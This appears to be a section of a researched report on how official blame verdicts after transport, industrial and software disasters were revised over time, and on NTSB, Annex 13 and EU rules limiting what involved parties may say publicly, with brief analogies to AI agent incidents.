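Accidents in transport and industry leave extensive records, which make it possible to trace a verdict over years and see what changed it. Several of the verdicts below came from official investigators or courts rather than from first-day press statements. Formal findings are supposed to test early verdicts, but some of these findings were wrong.

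### The changed route to Mount Erebus

On 28 November 1979, Air New Zealand flight 901, a sightseeing trip over Antarctica, flew into the lower slopes of Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. The airline had briefed the crew on a route down the middle of McMurdo Sound, over flat sea ice. Hours before take-off, airline staff changed the coordinates in the flight plan without telling the crew. The new route put the aircraft on a collision course with the mountain at any height below 12,450 feet.

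The airline at first denied that anything was wrong with the route. In February 1980 its chief executive, Morrie Davis, said the flight plan had been "accurate and entirely in order", according to erebus.co.nz's *Hon. Justice Peter Mahon*, a page sympathetic to the crew.

Ron Chippindale, New Zealand's chief inspector of air accidents, made the first official finding in a report the government released in June 1980. He attributed the crash to the captain's decision to descend below the minimum safe height. He knew about the changed coordinates and criticised the airline for them, but found no evidence that the change had misled the crew. NZHistory's *Erebus disaster* records his explanation that a probable cause was "the last thing that made the accident inevitable". That definition makes the pilot the cause of almost any crash in which a working aircraft hits the ground. Newspapers left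 out the other factors and ran headlines about the captain's error.

A royal commission led by High Court judge Peter Mahon then heard 52 witnesses over 75 days. In April 1981, Mahon cleared the crew completely and blamed the airline. *Reasons for rejecting claims of pilot error*, an article in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* archived on Papers Past, called the exoneration a major surprise.

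Mahon had evidence that Chippindale had lacked. Captain Jim Collins's widow and daughters testified that he had plotted the route on maps the night before the flight. He could only have done that with the old coordinates, so he had good reason to think he was over the sound. The Privy Council, the London court that then heard New Zealand's final appeals, singled out this testimony in a passage quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Merged* (2010).

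Mahon also interpreted the known facts differently. Chippindale thought the slope had looked to the pilots like an area of poor visibility, which would have made it reckless to fly on. Mahon concluded that they were in a whiteout, in which the air is clear but a white slope under white cloud looks like flat ice stretching to the horizon. Flying below the minimum heights was also weak evidence against the captain. As erebus.co.nz's *Chippindale Report* explains, most earlier Antarctic flights had done so, and the airline had advertised the low-level views.

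Mahon then went further than his evidence allowed. He listed ten factors and the absence of any one could have prevented the disaster, yet he named the airline's mistake as the single cause. He also accused its managers of "an orchestrated litany of lies". New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that he had exceeded his powers and hadn't let the accused managers answer the charge, and the Privy Council "very reluctantly" agreed in 1983. Neither court ruled on what caused the crash. The Press' *Privy Council's decision* (1983) reported that the ruling left the inquiry's basic findings unaltered. LawLink (2020) notes that the courts never formally struck the "litany of lies" passage from the report.

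Mahon's verdict on the crew is a reversal under the definitions used here, but it is still disputed. NZHistory's *Court action following Erebus disaster inquiry* records a narrower criticism that the pilot should have fixed his position independently before going below the minimum safe height, even though the crew had the wrong impression of the route. If that criticism is right, the outcome is a redistribution of blame rather than a reversal.

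### A cargo door from the sea floor

Mahon's new evidence was testimony, but for United Airlines flight 811 it was a piece of the aircraft. In February 1989 a cargo door tore off the Boeing 747 near Hawaii, and nine passengers died. The NTSB had not seen the door when it reported in April 1990 that somebody had failed to latch it properly and that damaged locks had hidden the mistake. It also criticised the lock's design and the airline's maintenance.

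Kevin and Susan Campbell, whose son Lee had died, studied the investigation's documents and argued that an electrical fault had opened the latches. The US Navy recovered the door from the Pacific later in 1990. After examining it, the NTSB reversed its own verdict. Its new report, issued in March 1992, blamed a faulty switch or wiring in the door's control system instead of the people who had closed the door.

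### Software that courts presumed to be working

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 local postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting, based on accounts kept by a computer system called Horizon. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, investigators accused the postmaster of taking or hiding the money.

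The law made that accusation hard to contest. Prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record once had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. That evidence was in the error logs of Fujitsu, which had built Horizon, and the defendants couldn't see them.

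Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for more of Horizon's records before her trial and didn't get them. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. In October 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the following month the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the engineer had known of bugs in the system and had not disclosed them in other cases. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness but went on defending Horizon.

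A civil claim by 555 branch operators, led by Alan Bates, discredited the verdicts. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, and a former Fujitsu engineer described how staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, more than ten years after her trial.

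In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, and ministers accepted that this would probably clear some guilty people. The court's decisions rested on the evidence in each case, but an acquittal under the Act doesn't establish what happened to the money in a particular branch.

The Horizon juries had only the accuser's account of how well its own system worked, so their guilty verdicts were weaker confirmation of the accusations than they appeared. The same thing could happen after an AI incident if a court or an employer treats an agent's log as accurate because nobody outside the developer can show otherwise. Horizon is also an unusually pure case of Elish's moral crumple zone, since in many of these branches the person nearest the machine had made no mistake.

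### Operators first, design later

The verdicts on Chernobyl and Texas City changed less completely. In both cases, the first account blamed the staff on duty, and later investigators agreed that the staff had made serious mistakes.

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout. That August, Soviet experts explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna. The following month, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers relied on the Soviet account in a report, INSAG-1, which put most of the blame on the operators for breaking a series of rules. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two of its engineers to ten years in a labour camp.

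The same advisers revised their account in 1992, in INSAG-7. By then two Soviet expert groups had re-examined the accident, and some of the rules the operators had supposedly broken turned out not to exist. For example, INSAG-1 had accepted that regulations forbade running the reactor for long below a certain power, but there was no such ban, though there should have been.

INSAG-7 also gave much more weight to the control rods. Each had a graphite section at its lower end. When a fully withdrawn rod entered the core, the graphite first displaced water, which absorbs neutrons, and so sped up the reaction at the bottom for a few seconds. Given the reactor's state that night, pressing the emergency shutdown button probably triggered or worsened the explosion. The designers had known about the effect since tests in 1983 but had neither corrected it nor made its danger clear to the operators.

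INSAG-7 still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged" and kept human error as a major element, so it shifted only part of the blame to the design. People who summarise it as "the design was to blame" repeat the original mistake of putting too much blame on one cause. The Soviet authorities had begun modifying the control rods at their other reactors of this type soon after the accident, and as with Amazon and xAI, the repairs were a better guide to the cause than the public account.

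At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, operators restarting a distillation tower on 23 March 2005 overfilled it with flammable liquid. The excess ran into an old vent stack, escaped into the air and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. In an interim report published less than eight weeks later, BP's own investigators covered the outdated stack and the decision to put office trailers near it. Presenting the report, Ross Pillari, the head of BP's American business, called the staff's mistakes "surprising and deeply disturbing". The company said that the explosion would not have happened if supervisors and operators had followed procedure, and that it would discipline some of them.

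The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, spent two years on its investigation and asked why trained staff would fill a tower about fifteen times too deep. It found that the level gauge had shown less than ten feet of liquid, and falling, when the true depth was over 150 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed. The operator at the controls was running three units at once and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The mistakes were not very surprising, because the level had gone above the gauge's range in most of the unit's recent start-ups. The board traced the disaster to failings at every level of BP, including cost-cutting by senior managers.

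BP could have found all of this in its own records, and its final report in December 2005 did examine the refinery's culture in more depth. The railway test from the first section explains why the interim statement lasted so long. Its sentence about procedures was true, because the explosion would not have happened without the operators' errors, but a working gauge would also have prevented it.

### The Mull of Kintyre

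On 2 June 1994 an RAF Chinook helicopter carrying four crew and 25 members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence services flew into a cloud-covered hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, in Scotland, killing all 29 people aboard. The helicopter had no voice recorder or flight data recorder. According to the few figures kept by its navigation computer, three seconds before impact it was far below the safe height for the area and climbing gently at a ground speed of about 174 knots.

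An RAF board of inquiry reported in February 1995 that it could not determine a definite cause, but thought the pilots had most probably chosen too slow a rate of climb to clear the hill. It made no finding of negligence. Two senior officers who reviewed the report, Sir John Day and Sir William Wratten, overruled it on that point and found both pilots, Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, "negligent to a gross degree".

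The RAF's rules allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) explains that the RAF added this test because the dead could not defend themselves before a board. The test is stricter than a criminal court's, since even a speculative doubt prevents the finding.

The two officers had treated a likely explanation as a certain one. If the board had thought it 80% likely that the pilots' choice of climb caused the crash, that would have justified calling it the most probable cause, but the remaining 20% would have ruled out a finding of negligence.

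Philip and colleagues found that the officers had dismissed several doubts. The civilian inspector who examined the wreckage had warned that he could not verify that the helicopter was working properly before impact. He had found no evidence of a contributing malfunction, but fire had damaged much of the wreckage, so this did not prove there had been none. Day had relied on his own judgement of the aircraft instead. Neither officer had considered why experienced pilots would act against their training, because they regarded the question as speculation. The review concluded that the officers had in effect presumed negligence to fill the gap in the evidence.

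In July 2011, sixteen years after the officers' verdict, the government accepted the review and set the finding aside (Parallel Parliament, *Mull of Kintyre Review*, 2011). It also apologised to the pilots' families. A parliamentary committee had called the finding unjustified in 2000, and a second later agreed, but the Ministry of Defence resisted both. In 1995 the ministry had also failed to tell the defence secretary that the board and the reviewing officers disagreed.

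The minister told Parliament that the review did not claim to explain why the helicopter crashed (Parallel Parliament, 2011). The reversal therefore withdrew the original blame without offering another cause. In Johnson and Seifert's warehouse experiment, people who received this kind of correction kept relying on the original story.

Relatives of the passengers have sought an independent investigation, citing evidence that the ministry's own test centre had serious concerns about the airworthiness of this version of the Chinook before the crash. In July 2026 a High Court judge refused to let their claim proceed. According to Scottish Legal News' *Chinook crash legal challenge against MoD thrown out*, he held that they should have brought it soon after the 2011 review. He did not rule on whether the helicopter was safe. By September the ministry was preparing to present an internal review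 to Parliament. The families objected that the ministry cannot "mark its own homework" (Baker, 2026, *Chinook families urge Labour MPs at party conference to press PM*) and were asking for a judge to lead a review instead.

### Reopening an NTSB report

The NTSB is one of the few investigating bodies with a standing procedure for revising its conclusions. Its rules, reproduced in FindLaw's *Petitions for reconsideration or modification of report*, let a party to the investigation or anyone else with a direct interest ask it to reconsider its findings and probable cause. The petitioner must either present new evidence and explain why it wasn't available earlier, or show in detail that the findings are wrong. The NTSB won't consider arguments it has already heard. The other parties have 90 days to comment, and there is normally no hearing.

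Petitioners cannot appeal to the courts when the NTSB refuses to reconsider a finding of probable cause. Yatish Joshi asked the NTSB to reconsider a report that identified his daughter Georgina, the pilot in a fatal crash, as its most likely cause. The NTSB refused, and in 2015 a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Griffith, held that it had no power to review the refusal. The court reasoned that a finding of probable cause is not a final order and has no legal effect on anyone.

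There is no time limit on petitions challenging the official cause of a crash. The law firm Fox Rothschild, writing on JD Supra, mentions a petition filed in 2015 about the 1959 crash that killed the singer Buddy Holly. A 2013 petition challenged the finding on TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off New York in 1996. Neither petition changed the official cause.

The NTSB does not appear to publish a count of petitions filed and granted, so nobody can calculate a success rate from public figures. AIN's *NTSB Revises Probable Cause for Citation Accident* (2024) calls a successful petition rare. Even a precise rate would be weak evidence of how many reports are wrong, because most crashes lead to no petition. A manufacturer has lawyers and engineers who can write one, but a private pilot's family may not know the procedure exists.

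The successful petition that AIN reported concerned a Cessna Citation that crashed in Indiana on 30 November 2018, killing the pilot and two passengers. About two minutes after take-off, the small jet began an uncommanded roll to the left in cloud, and it hit the ground 35 seconds later. The owner had fitted it with Tamarack's ATLAS system, which adds extensions to the wings. A small panel on each extension tilts automatically to reduce the load on the wing. The two panels should move together, and if only one tilts, the aircraft can roll.

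In November 2021 the NTSB concluded that the left panel had probably deployed without the right one. Tamarack filed a petition in January 2022, and a new investigator reviewed the case. In February 2024 the NTSB granted the petition in part. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2024) gives the reasons for doubt:

- Impact marks on the left actuator matched three different panel positions, and investigators could not tell which mark came first.
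- An electrical connector had bent pins, but the crash itself may have bent them.
- In a flight test, a near-full failure made the aircraft roll at more than 20 degrees per second. The Citation rolled at about 5.
- The aircraft had no flight data recorder, and ATLAS kept no record of what its panels did.

The slow roll is probably the strongest point in Tamarack's favor, though it isn't conclusive. The test used the worst possible fuel imbalance, and the NTSB acknowledged that a partial failure might have produced a gentler roll. The revised probable cause is the pilot's inability to regain control after a roll that began for unknown reasons.

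Tamarack's press release, *Extremely Unusual NTSB Reconsideration and Reversal Applauded by Tamarack* (Aviation Defence Universe, 2024), called this a reversal, and it is one under the definitions used here. The NTSB decided that the evidence was too weak to blame ATLAS, but it did not rule ATLAS out as a cause. It also did not shift much of the blame to the pilot, since it thought he probably hadn't commanded the roll and had been working normally until the autopilot cut out.

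By then the suspicion had already seriously harmed Tamarack. In May 2019, two and a half years before the first report, the FAA grounded all 91 aircraft with the system, and the company soon filed for bankruptcy protection. AOPA's *NTSB reverses findings that pinned fatal accident on Tamarack winglets* notes that the FAA cited six other reports of uncommanded rolls in addition to the crash. A regulator can reasonably ground a fleet on that evidence without claiming to know why one aircraft crashed.

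AOPA, the American private pilots' association, describes the change as "rare (if not unprecedented)". The NTSB had set a precedent when it revised its United 811 report after examining the aircraft's door, but this time it had only the old evidence.

### What it took to change a verdict

| Case | First verdict | Later finding | Time between them | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air New Zealand 901 | Captain descended too low (June 1980) | Airline changed the route (April 1981) | 10 months | Family testimony, a second inquiry |
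| United 811 | Badly latched door (April 1990) | Electrical fault (March 1992) | 23 months | Recovered door |
| Horizon, Seema Misra | Theft (October 2010) | Conviction unsafe (April 2021) | 10 years | Error logs obtained in a lawsuit |
| Chernobyl | Operators broke rules (1986) | Reactor design as well as operators (1992) | 6 years | Soviet re-examination |
| BP Texas City | Staff ignored procedures (May 2005) | Failings at every level of BP (March 2007) | 22 months | Independent investigators |
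| RAF Chinook | Gross negligence (1995) | Finding set aside, cause unknown (July 2011) | 16 years | Correct standard of proof |
| Indiana Citation | Wing system failed (November 2021) | Cause of roll unknown (February 2024) | 27 months | Same evidence, new investigator |

The United case was the only one in which the answer depended on an object that nobody had been able to examine. In the others, someone already had the evidence. The designers of Chernobyl's control rods had their test results, Fujitsu had its error log, BP had the records of earlier start-ups, and Collins's family knew about the maps before Chippindale reported. Somebody had to ask them for it, or have the power to make a company hand it over.

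The two longest delays were in cases where the organisation that had issued or sought the verdict kept defending it for years and could outspend its critics. The shortest was in the Erebus case, where the government announced a second inquiry before the first report was public, so Mahon could question Chippindale as a witness while memories were fresh.

Relatives or the accused kept pressing several of these cases, so the list is a poor sample of wrongful verdicts. A pilot with no family to write letters for sixteen years would still be officially negligent. But relatives can be wrong, and their persistence is not evidence that a verdict was mistaken.

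### Early verdicts that held

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings flight 9525 flew into a mountain in the French Alps with 150 people on board. Two days later the prosecutor in Marseille, Brice Robin, announced that the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, had apparently crashed the plane on purpose. Pilots' groups objected that the announcement came far too soon.

Robin concluded from the cockpit voice recording that the co-pilot, Lubitz, had acted deliberately. Investigators could hear the captain leave, Lubitz breathing normally, and the captain then trying to break down the locked door. The flight data recorder, which searchers found a week later, showed that Lubitz had set the autopilot to descend and had then increased the speed. He had also practised similar settings on the outbound flight that morning. In March 2016 France's air accident investigators confirmed Robin's conclusion. A year later Lubitz's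 father presented an expert who disputed it, but the official finding did not change.

The investigators added findings that the prosecutor could not have known within two days. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for Lubitz shortly before the crash, and nobody had told the airline. The investigators also pointed to unclear rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and to pilots' fear of losing their income if they report an illness. The case is better labelled a confirmation because the investigation upheld both the culprit and the cause, although a strict reader could call the added findings a redistribution of blame.

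Christine Negroni, an aviation journalist, argues that early speculation by informed outsiders does more good than harm. When a charter jet carrying a Brazilian football team ran out of fuel and crashed in Colombia, for example, she quickly found that the aircraft's range was about 2,000 miles and the flight about 1,800, and reported that it might have run out of fuel. She also credits outsiders with challenging the pilot-error finding in the Erebus crash, and says that evidence within days of the TWA 800 explosion pointed to the fuel tank, a cause the NTSB took four years to confirm.

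Negroni's successful guesses, like Robin's, rested on evidence about the mechanism itself, such as a recording or a fuel calculation that anyone could check, whereas the first verdict on Chernobyl relied on the word of the reactor's owners. But her list includes only successes. After TWA 800, many people were equally sure that a bomb or a missile had brought the aircraft down, and the FBI spent sixteen months looking for a crime before it found no evidence of one. She also gives journalists too much credit by suggesting that they overturned the finding of ice on the wings in the 1985 Arrow Air crash. The Canadian investigators had split five to four, and a retired judge who reviewed the case thought the evidence didn't establish either side's theory.

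### Pilot error as a first guess

Air Facts' *Ignore the YouTube crash detectives* makes a bolder case for quick judgement, at least in private flying. If 70% to 80% of accidents are due to pilot error, it argues, anyone who knows only that a plane has crashed should assume that the pilot was at fault. Assuming otherwise is *base-rate neglect*, which means ignoring how common something is because the details of one case are exciting. Its example is a Pilatus PC-12 that crashed off North Carolina in 2022, killing eight people. Online commentators suspected a control failure or a medical emergency, but the NTSB found that the pilot had been struggling with the avionics and lost control of a working aircraft.

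This is a sound bet. It also helps correct for the selection of cases in this section. Routine crashes caused by pilot error don't lead to royal commissions, so the section consists mainly of famous cases in which blaming the person at the controls was wrong or incomplete.

The article goes further, though, and recommends assuming pilot error "even if there are tantalizing clues that suggest otherwise". Whether that is reasonable depends on how strong the clue is. At a base rate of 75%, the odds of pilot error are 3 to 1. Suppose a witness heard something that is four times as likely after a mechanical failure or other non-pilot cause as after pilot error. The odds become 3 to 4, so the probability of pilot error falls to about 43%. Any clue more than three times as likely under the alternatives makes pilot error the less likely explanation. A recently fitted control system with six reports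 of uncommanded rolls could easily be such a clue, although the investigators never established what caused the Citation's roll.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often AI agent incidents come from users, models or permissions, so a company that assumes "user error" does so without a base rate.

Analysts get the 70% to 80% figure by counting the causes given in official reports. If investigators tend to name the last person who could have prevented a crash, as Chippindale did, the figure will reflect that habit, and using it to support the next verdict of pilot error is partly circular. A hurried analyst might, for example, file the Citation crash under pilot error because its revised probable cause begins with "the pilot's inability to regain airplane control", although the NTSB's own coded finding is "Not determined".

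In 2004, Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow and Michael Holloway of NASA counted the causes named in selected US aviation accident reports from 1996 to 2003. They found more accidents attributed to human error than to any other single factor, which supports the Air Facts argument. But many of the reports also described wider problems in management and regulation, which investigators were more likely to list as contributory causes than as primary ones. These were serious accidents, so the balance may differ for a private pilot flying alone, who has no managers. Where an organisation is involved, counting only primary causes will give a high figure for human error and leave out much of what the investigators found.

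## Rules limiting what involved parties may say

Many first statements about an accident come from a company whose product or staff may have contributed to it. Under the *party system*, the NTSB lets such a company's engineers help investigate a US transport accident if the company stops discussing it in public. The system exists mainly to give the NTSB access to outside experts, but it is also one of the few working restraints on early blame verdicts.

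### Joining an investigation

According to NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees and each year handles about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. It can't employ a specialist on every engine and railway signal, so it brings in specialists from the organisations that make or operate the equipment.

The rules are in 49 CFR Part 831, the US federal regulations on NTSB investigations. Under section 831.11, as of February 2026, the NTSB investigator in charge decides which organisations may join an investigation. An organisation qualifies only if its employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and it can supply suitable technical staff. After a cargo plane crash, the airline, the aircraft manufacturer, the engine maker and the pilots' union could qualify. In aviation, only the FAA has a right to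 take part.

Lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants may not serve as a party's representatives. Where practicable, people directly involved in the accident may not serve either.

Each representative signs a one-page form, the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. They agree to follow the NTSB's instructions and to withhold nothing relevant. They also certify that they are taking part to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for a lawsuit. Other federal agencies don't have to sign, but the same limits apply to them.

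Parties see the evidence firsthand. Their engineers work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, on subjects such as the engines or the flight recorders. They sign the group's notes, can record an objection, and may comment on a draft of the factual report. If a part is dangerous, its manufacturer learns this early enough to act. Parties may later submit their own proposed findings and probable cause, but the NTSB's staff do the official analysis without the parties.

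Besides staying silent, a party that joins the investigation must tell the investigator in charge if it reviews its own procedures because of the accident, and must hand over the findings. Amazon had no such obligation when it reviewed the Kiro outage, and it published only its conclusion.

### Who may speak, and about what

An NTSB board member is normally the official spokesperson at the scene. Section 831.13 forbids parties from releasing information from the investigation before the NTSB does, with a few exceptions. A party may tell its own staff what they need to know to fix a safety problem. It needs the approval of the investigator in charge to release most other facts, including in updates to customers. A party may not comment publicly on a fact even after the NTSB has announced it at the scene.

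The regulation covers "information", but in guidance attached to the form, the NTSB also tells parties not to offer outsiders opinions or analysis of the accident. The limits on discussing facts inside the company normally end when fact-finding ends. The ban on public comment about the probable cause lasts until the board adopts its final report, often more than a year after the accident.

A party that breaks these rules may be removed from the investigation. Part 831 also mentions civil penalties of up to $2,111, but these apply to violations of particular sections of the underlying statute, and the guidance mentions only removal as a penalty for unauthorized statements.

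The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, enter property and take wreckage, whether or not the owner is a party to the investigation. A company has to keep quiet only if it accepts party status. If it declines, Part 831 doesn't stop it from blaming anyone.

### International and European rules

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, sets the standards for investigating air accidents. It places duties on governments, which must put them into national law or declare any differences between that law and the annex. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. Other countries with a stake, such as the one where the aircraft was designed, each appoint an *accredited representative*, and engineers from their companies can attend as the representative's advisers.

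Representatives and advisers may not reveal the progress or findings of the investigation without the lead country's consent. Annex 13 itself sets no penalty for a company that breaks this rule. The NTSB partly makes up for this by applying its own limits to companies that advise it on foreign investigations, so Boeing must still follow them when one of its aircraft crashes abroad.

EU Regulation 996/2010 goes further and imposes professional secrecy on investigators and on anyone they call on to take part or contribute. It applies directly as law in every member state, and each state must set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties. Investigators may publish facts, and even preliminary conclusions, if this doesn't compromise the investigation, but they must inform victims and relatives first.

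| | NTSB party rules | Annex 13 | EU Regulation 996/2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to keep quiet | Organisations that accept party status | Other countries' representatives and their advisers | Investigators and anyone who takes part or contributes |
| Why they have to | Condition of taking part | International standard, enforced through national law | Legal duty |
| What they may not reveal | Investigation information, or views on the cause | Progress and findings | Whatever professional secrecy covers |
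| Penalty | Loss of access or party status | None in the annex | Set by each member state |

None of these systems clearly stops a company that takes no part in the investigation from publicly interpreting its own records. Professional secrecy mainly covers what people learn by taking part. An airline that announced a theory based on its own maintenance files might go against the spirit of the European rules without breaking the law.

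A legal duty doesn't prevent leaks either. The European regulation had been in force for more than four years when the Germanwings plane crashed in March 2015. A day after the crash, before the Marseille prosecutor made his announcement, The New York Times reported that one pilot had been locked out of the cockpit, citing an official involved in the investigation.

### Tesla and the Mountain View crash

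On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving a Tesla Model X on Autopilot along Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. The car steered out of its lane where an exit lane split off, sped up and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Huang died of his injuries. A metal cushion in front of the barrier should have absorbed some of the force, but an earlier crash had crushed it and nobody had replaced it.

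Tesla became a party to the NTSB's investigation but kept making public statements. On 27 March it blamed the severity of the crash on the crushed highway cushion. Three days later it disclosed that Autopilot had been on, that Huang had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB publicly complained about these disclosures.

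On 10 April Tesla went further and said the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention, despite multiple warnings. It also said that, according to his family, he had known Autopilot was unreliable at that spot.

The NTSB then announced it had revoked Tesla's party status. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said he had told Elon Musk by telephone on the evening of 11 April and by letter the next day. According to NPR (2018), the agency said Tesla had published information the NTSB had not yet verified, and that such partial accounts tend to lead people to guess wrongly about why a crash happened.

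Tesla disputed who had ended the arrangement. It told NPR that the NTSB had warned it the week before that it would lose its place in the investigation if it made more statements. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw on 10 April so that it could correct misleading claims about Autopilot. It accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety, and of giving the press incomplete information while trying to keep Tesla quiet.

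If Tesla's own account is right, it knew the consequences of speaking and spoke anyway. The case is therefore a better test of the rules than an accidental breach would have been. Removal punished Tesla, but the prospect of removal did not stop the company from speaking.

The NTSB's preliminary report, in June 2018, made Tesla's 10 April statement look misleading. The car had warned Huang to hold the wheel, but more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the final minute, it had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 34 seconds. A reader of Tesla's statement could easily have thought the warnings came just before the crash.

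In February 2020 the NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car towards the barrier, because of the system's limitations, and Huang not reacting. It said he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. It found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers contributed to the crash. It also found that the damaged cushion had made Huang's injuries worse, and blamed the California Highway Patrol for not reporting the damage and the state's transport department for slow repairs.

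Tesla was right about the cushion and probably right that Huang was distracted, but its 10 April statement didn't explain why the car had steered towards a barrier. Its account stood for nearly two years until the NTSB issued a finding on cause, which redistributed the blame. Tesla settled a lawsuit by Huang's family in April 2024, so no jury weighed the two explanations.

### UPS, its pilots' union and Boeing

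The NTSB rarely removes a party from an investigation. The Wall Street Journal article that NPR quoted gave one earlier example, involving a UPS cargo plane that crashed while approaching Birmingham, Alabama, in August 2013, killing both pilots. UPS and the pilots' union were parties to the investigation, and the NTSB removed them in August 2014 after both had commented publicly on the accident.

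The dispute was largely about pilot fatigue, which the union linked to the rules on cargo pilots' working hours. When one party makes its case in public, the other has a reason to respond. Removing both at least avoided rewarding whichever spoke first.

But the timing weakened the punishment, because the NTSB adopted its findings only weeks later, after both parties had taken part in nearly all the fact-finding. The NTSB attributed the crash to the crew's decision to continue an unstable approach and their failure to monitor their altitude, and listed fatigue among the contributing factors.

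The regulation in force in 2014 was stricter about disclosure, and parties needed prior approval to release any information about an accident before the NTSB's initial release (NTSB, 2014). It was looser about proposed findings, which any organisation whose staff or products were involved could submit. Today only designated parties can submit them, so a company that the NTSB removes as a party also loses its formal chance to argue for a different probable cause.

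In June 2024, Boeing, a party to the investigation of the Alaska Airlines door plug, held a briefing for journalists at its factory near Seattle. An executive discussed how workers had come to leave out the bolts. The NTSB said that Boeing had released non-public information and offered its own analysis of the cause. It also objected that Boeing had described the investigation as a search for the person responsible for the work, when the NTSB was trying to determine the probable cause, not to blame an individual.

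The NTSB let Boeing remain a party but took away its access to information from the investigation and its right to question other participants at a hearing that August. The NTSB said it would subpoena any records it needed and would give details of the briefing to the Department of Justice. The department had already concluded that Boeing had broken an earlier criminal settlement and was deciding whether to prosecute. In some ways this was harsher than removal, because Boeing lost the main benefit of being a party without gaining the freedom to speak.

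Boeing apologised, saying it had meant to make its own responsibility clear. Its account of missing paperwork was broadly consistent with the NTSB's final explanation a year later. The NTSB therefore punished Boeing for speaking, not for being wrong or shifting blame outside the company. A strict rule may be easier to enforce because nobody has to judge whether an early statement is accurate, but it discourages companies from admitting fault.

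No comparable sanction appears to have followed in 2025 or 2026.

### Air India 171 and official silence

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed seconds after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) led the investigation. Boeing followed the international rules and referred questions to the AAIB.

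The verdict on the pilots began with a leak. Two days before the preliminary report, The Wall Street Journal cited people familiar with US officials' early assessments in reporting that investigators were focusing on the pilots' actions and on the switches that control fuel to the engines.

In its preliminary report, published on 12 July, the AAIB found that both switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart, shortly after take-off, and that both engines then lost thrust. The switches returned to "run" about ten seconds later, too late for the engines to recover.

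The report also paraphrased one exchange from the cockpit voice recording. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The AAIB did not identify the speakers or give the time of the exchange.

Many readers took this as proof that a pilot had moved the switches deliberately. Within a week The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to its sources, the recording suggested the captain, Sumeet Sabharwal, had moved them. Sabharwal had died in the crash and could not respond. The AAIB then appealed against premature conclusions, and NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called such reports premature and speculative.

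The exchange shows that one pilot believed the other had cut the fuel. It doesn't show whether he saw a hand on the switches or guessed from the loss of engine power, or whether the other pilot's denial was true. The same report mentioned a 2018 FAA advisory about faulty locks on similar switches in other Boeing aircraft, which was much harder to turn into a headline than the exchange. Air India had not acted on the advisory because it was not compulsory.

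Partial disclosure seems to have done more harm in this case than either full disclosure or none would have. It gave people a reason to blame the pilots but too little evidence to test that theory. A transcript of the relevant seconds, with times and speakers, would have given outsiders more evidence. Leaving out the exchange would have protected the pilots for longer, but only if the leaks had stopped. People might also have accused the AAIB of hiding it.

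The AAIB later refused to share the recording with an outside committee or the public. It told India's Supreme Court that there was an "absolute statutory prohibition" on doing so, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). Annex 13 also requires governments to keep cockpit audio from the public, partly so that pilots will speak freely while being recorded. However, it allows investigators to include relevant parts of a transcript in their final report.

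Sabharwal's father and a safety charity asked the court for an independent investigation, arguing that nobody could trust the official one without independent access to the recording. According to Yadav's *Air India crash report likely in Oct*, the AAIB replied that the law gave it sole authority to investigate and left no basis for a parallel inquiry. The AAIB therefore controls both the main evidence and its only official interpretation. Its rules keep the captain's last words from the public and also prevent his family from using them to defend him.

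The Federation of Indian Pilots had no official part in the investigation, so it was free to make its own case. In June 2026 it publicised simulator tests. *FPJ Exclusive* (Chitra) reported that the tests suggested the switches had stayed in "run" during the first seconds of the flight and that the cause might be electrical. Simulator tests show how a modelled aircraft behaves, so they can raise doubts about the official account but can't establish what happened on this flight. The federation also has an interest in clearing pilots. *Air India Crash* (Jain, 2026) reported that the Supreme Court asked the government to let the federation submit its material to the AAIB.

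In the United States, a pilots' union can become a party to an NTSB investigation, which gives it access to the evidence but stops it from publicising its theory. The federation was free to speak but had little access to the evidence. Under NTSB-style rules, it might have made fewer public claims and better-informed private ones.

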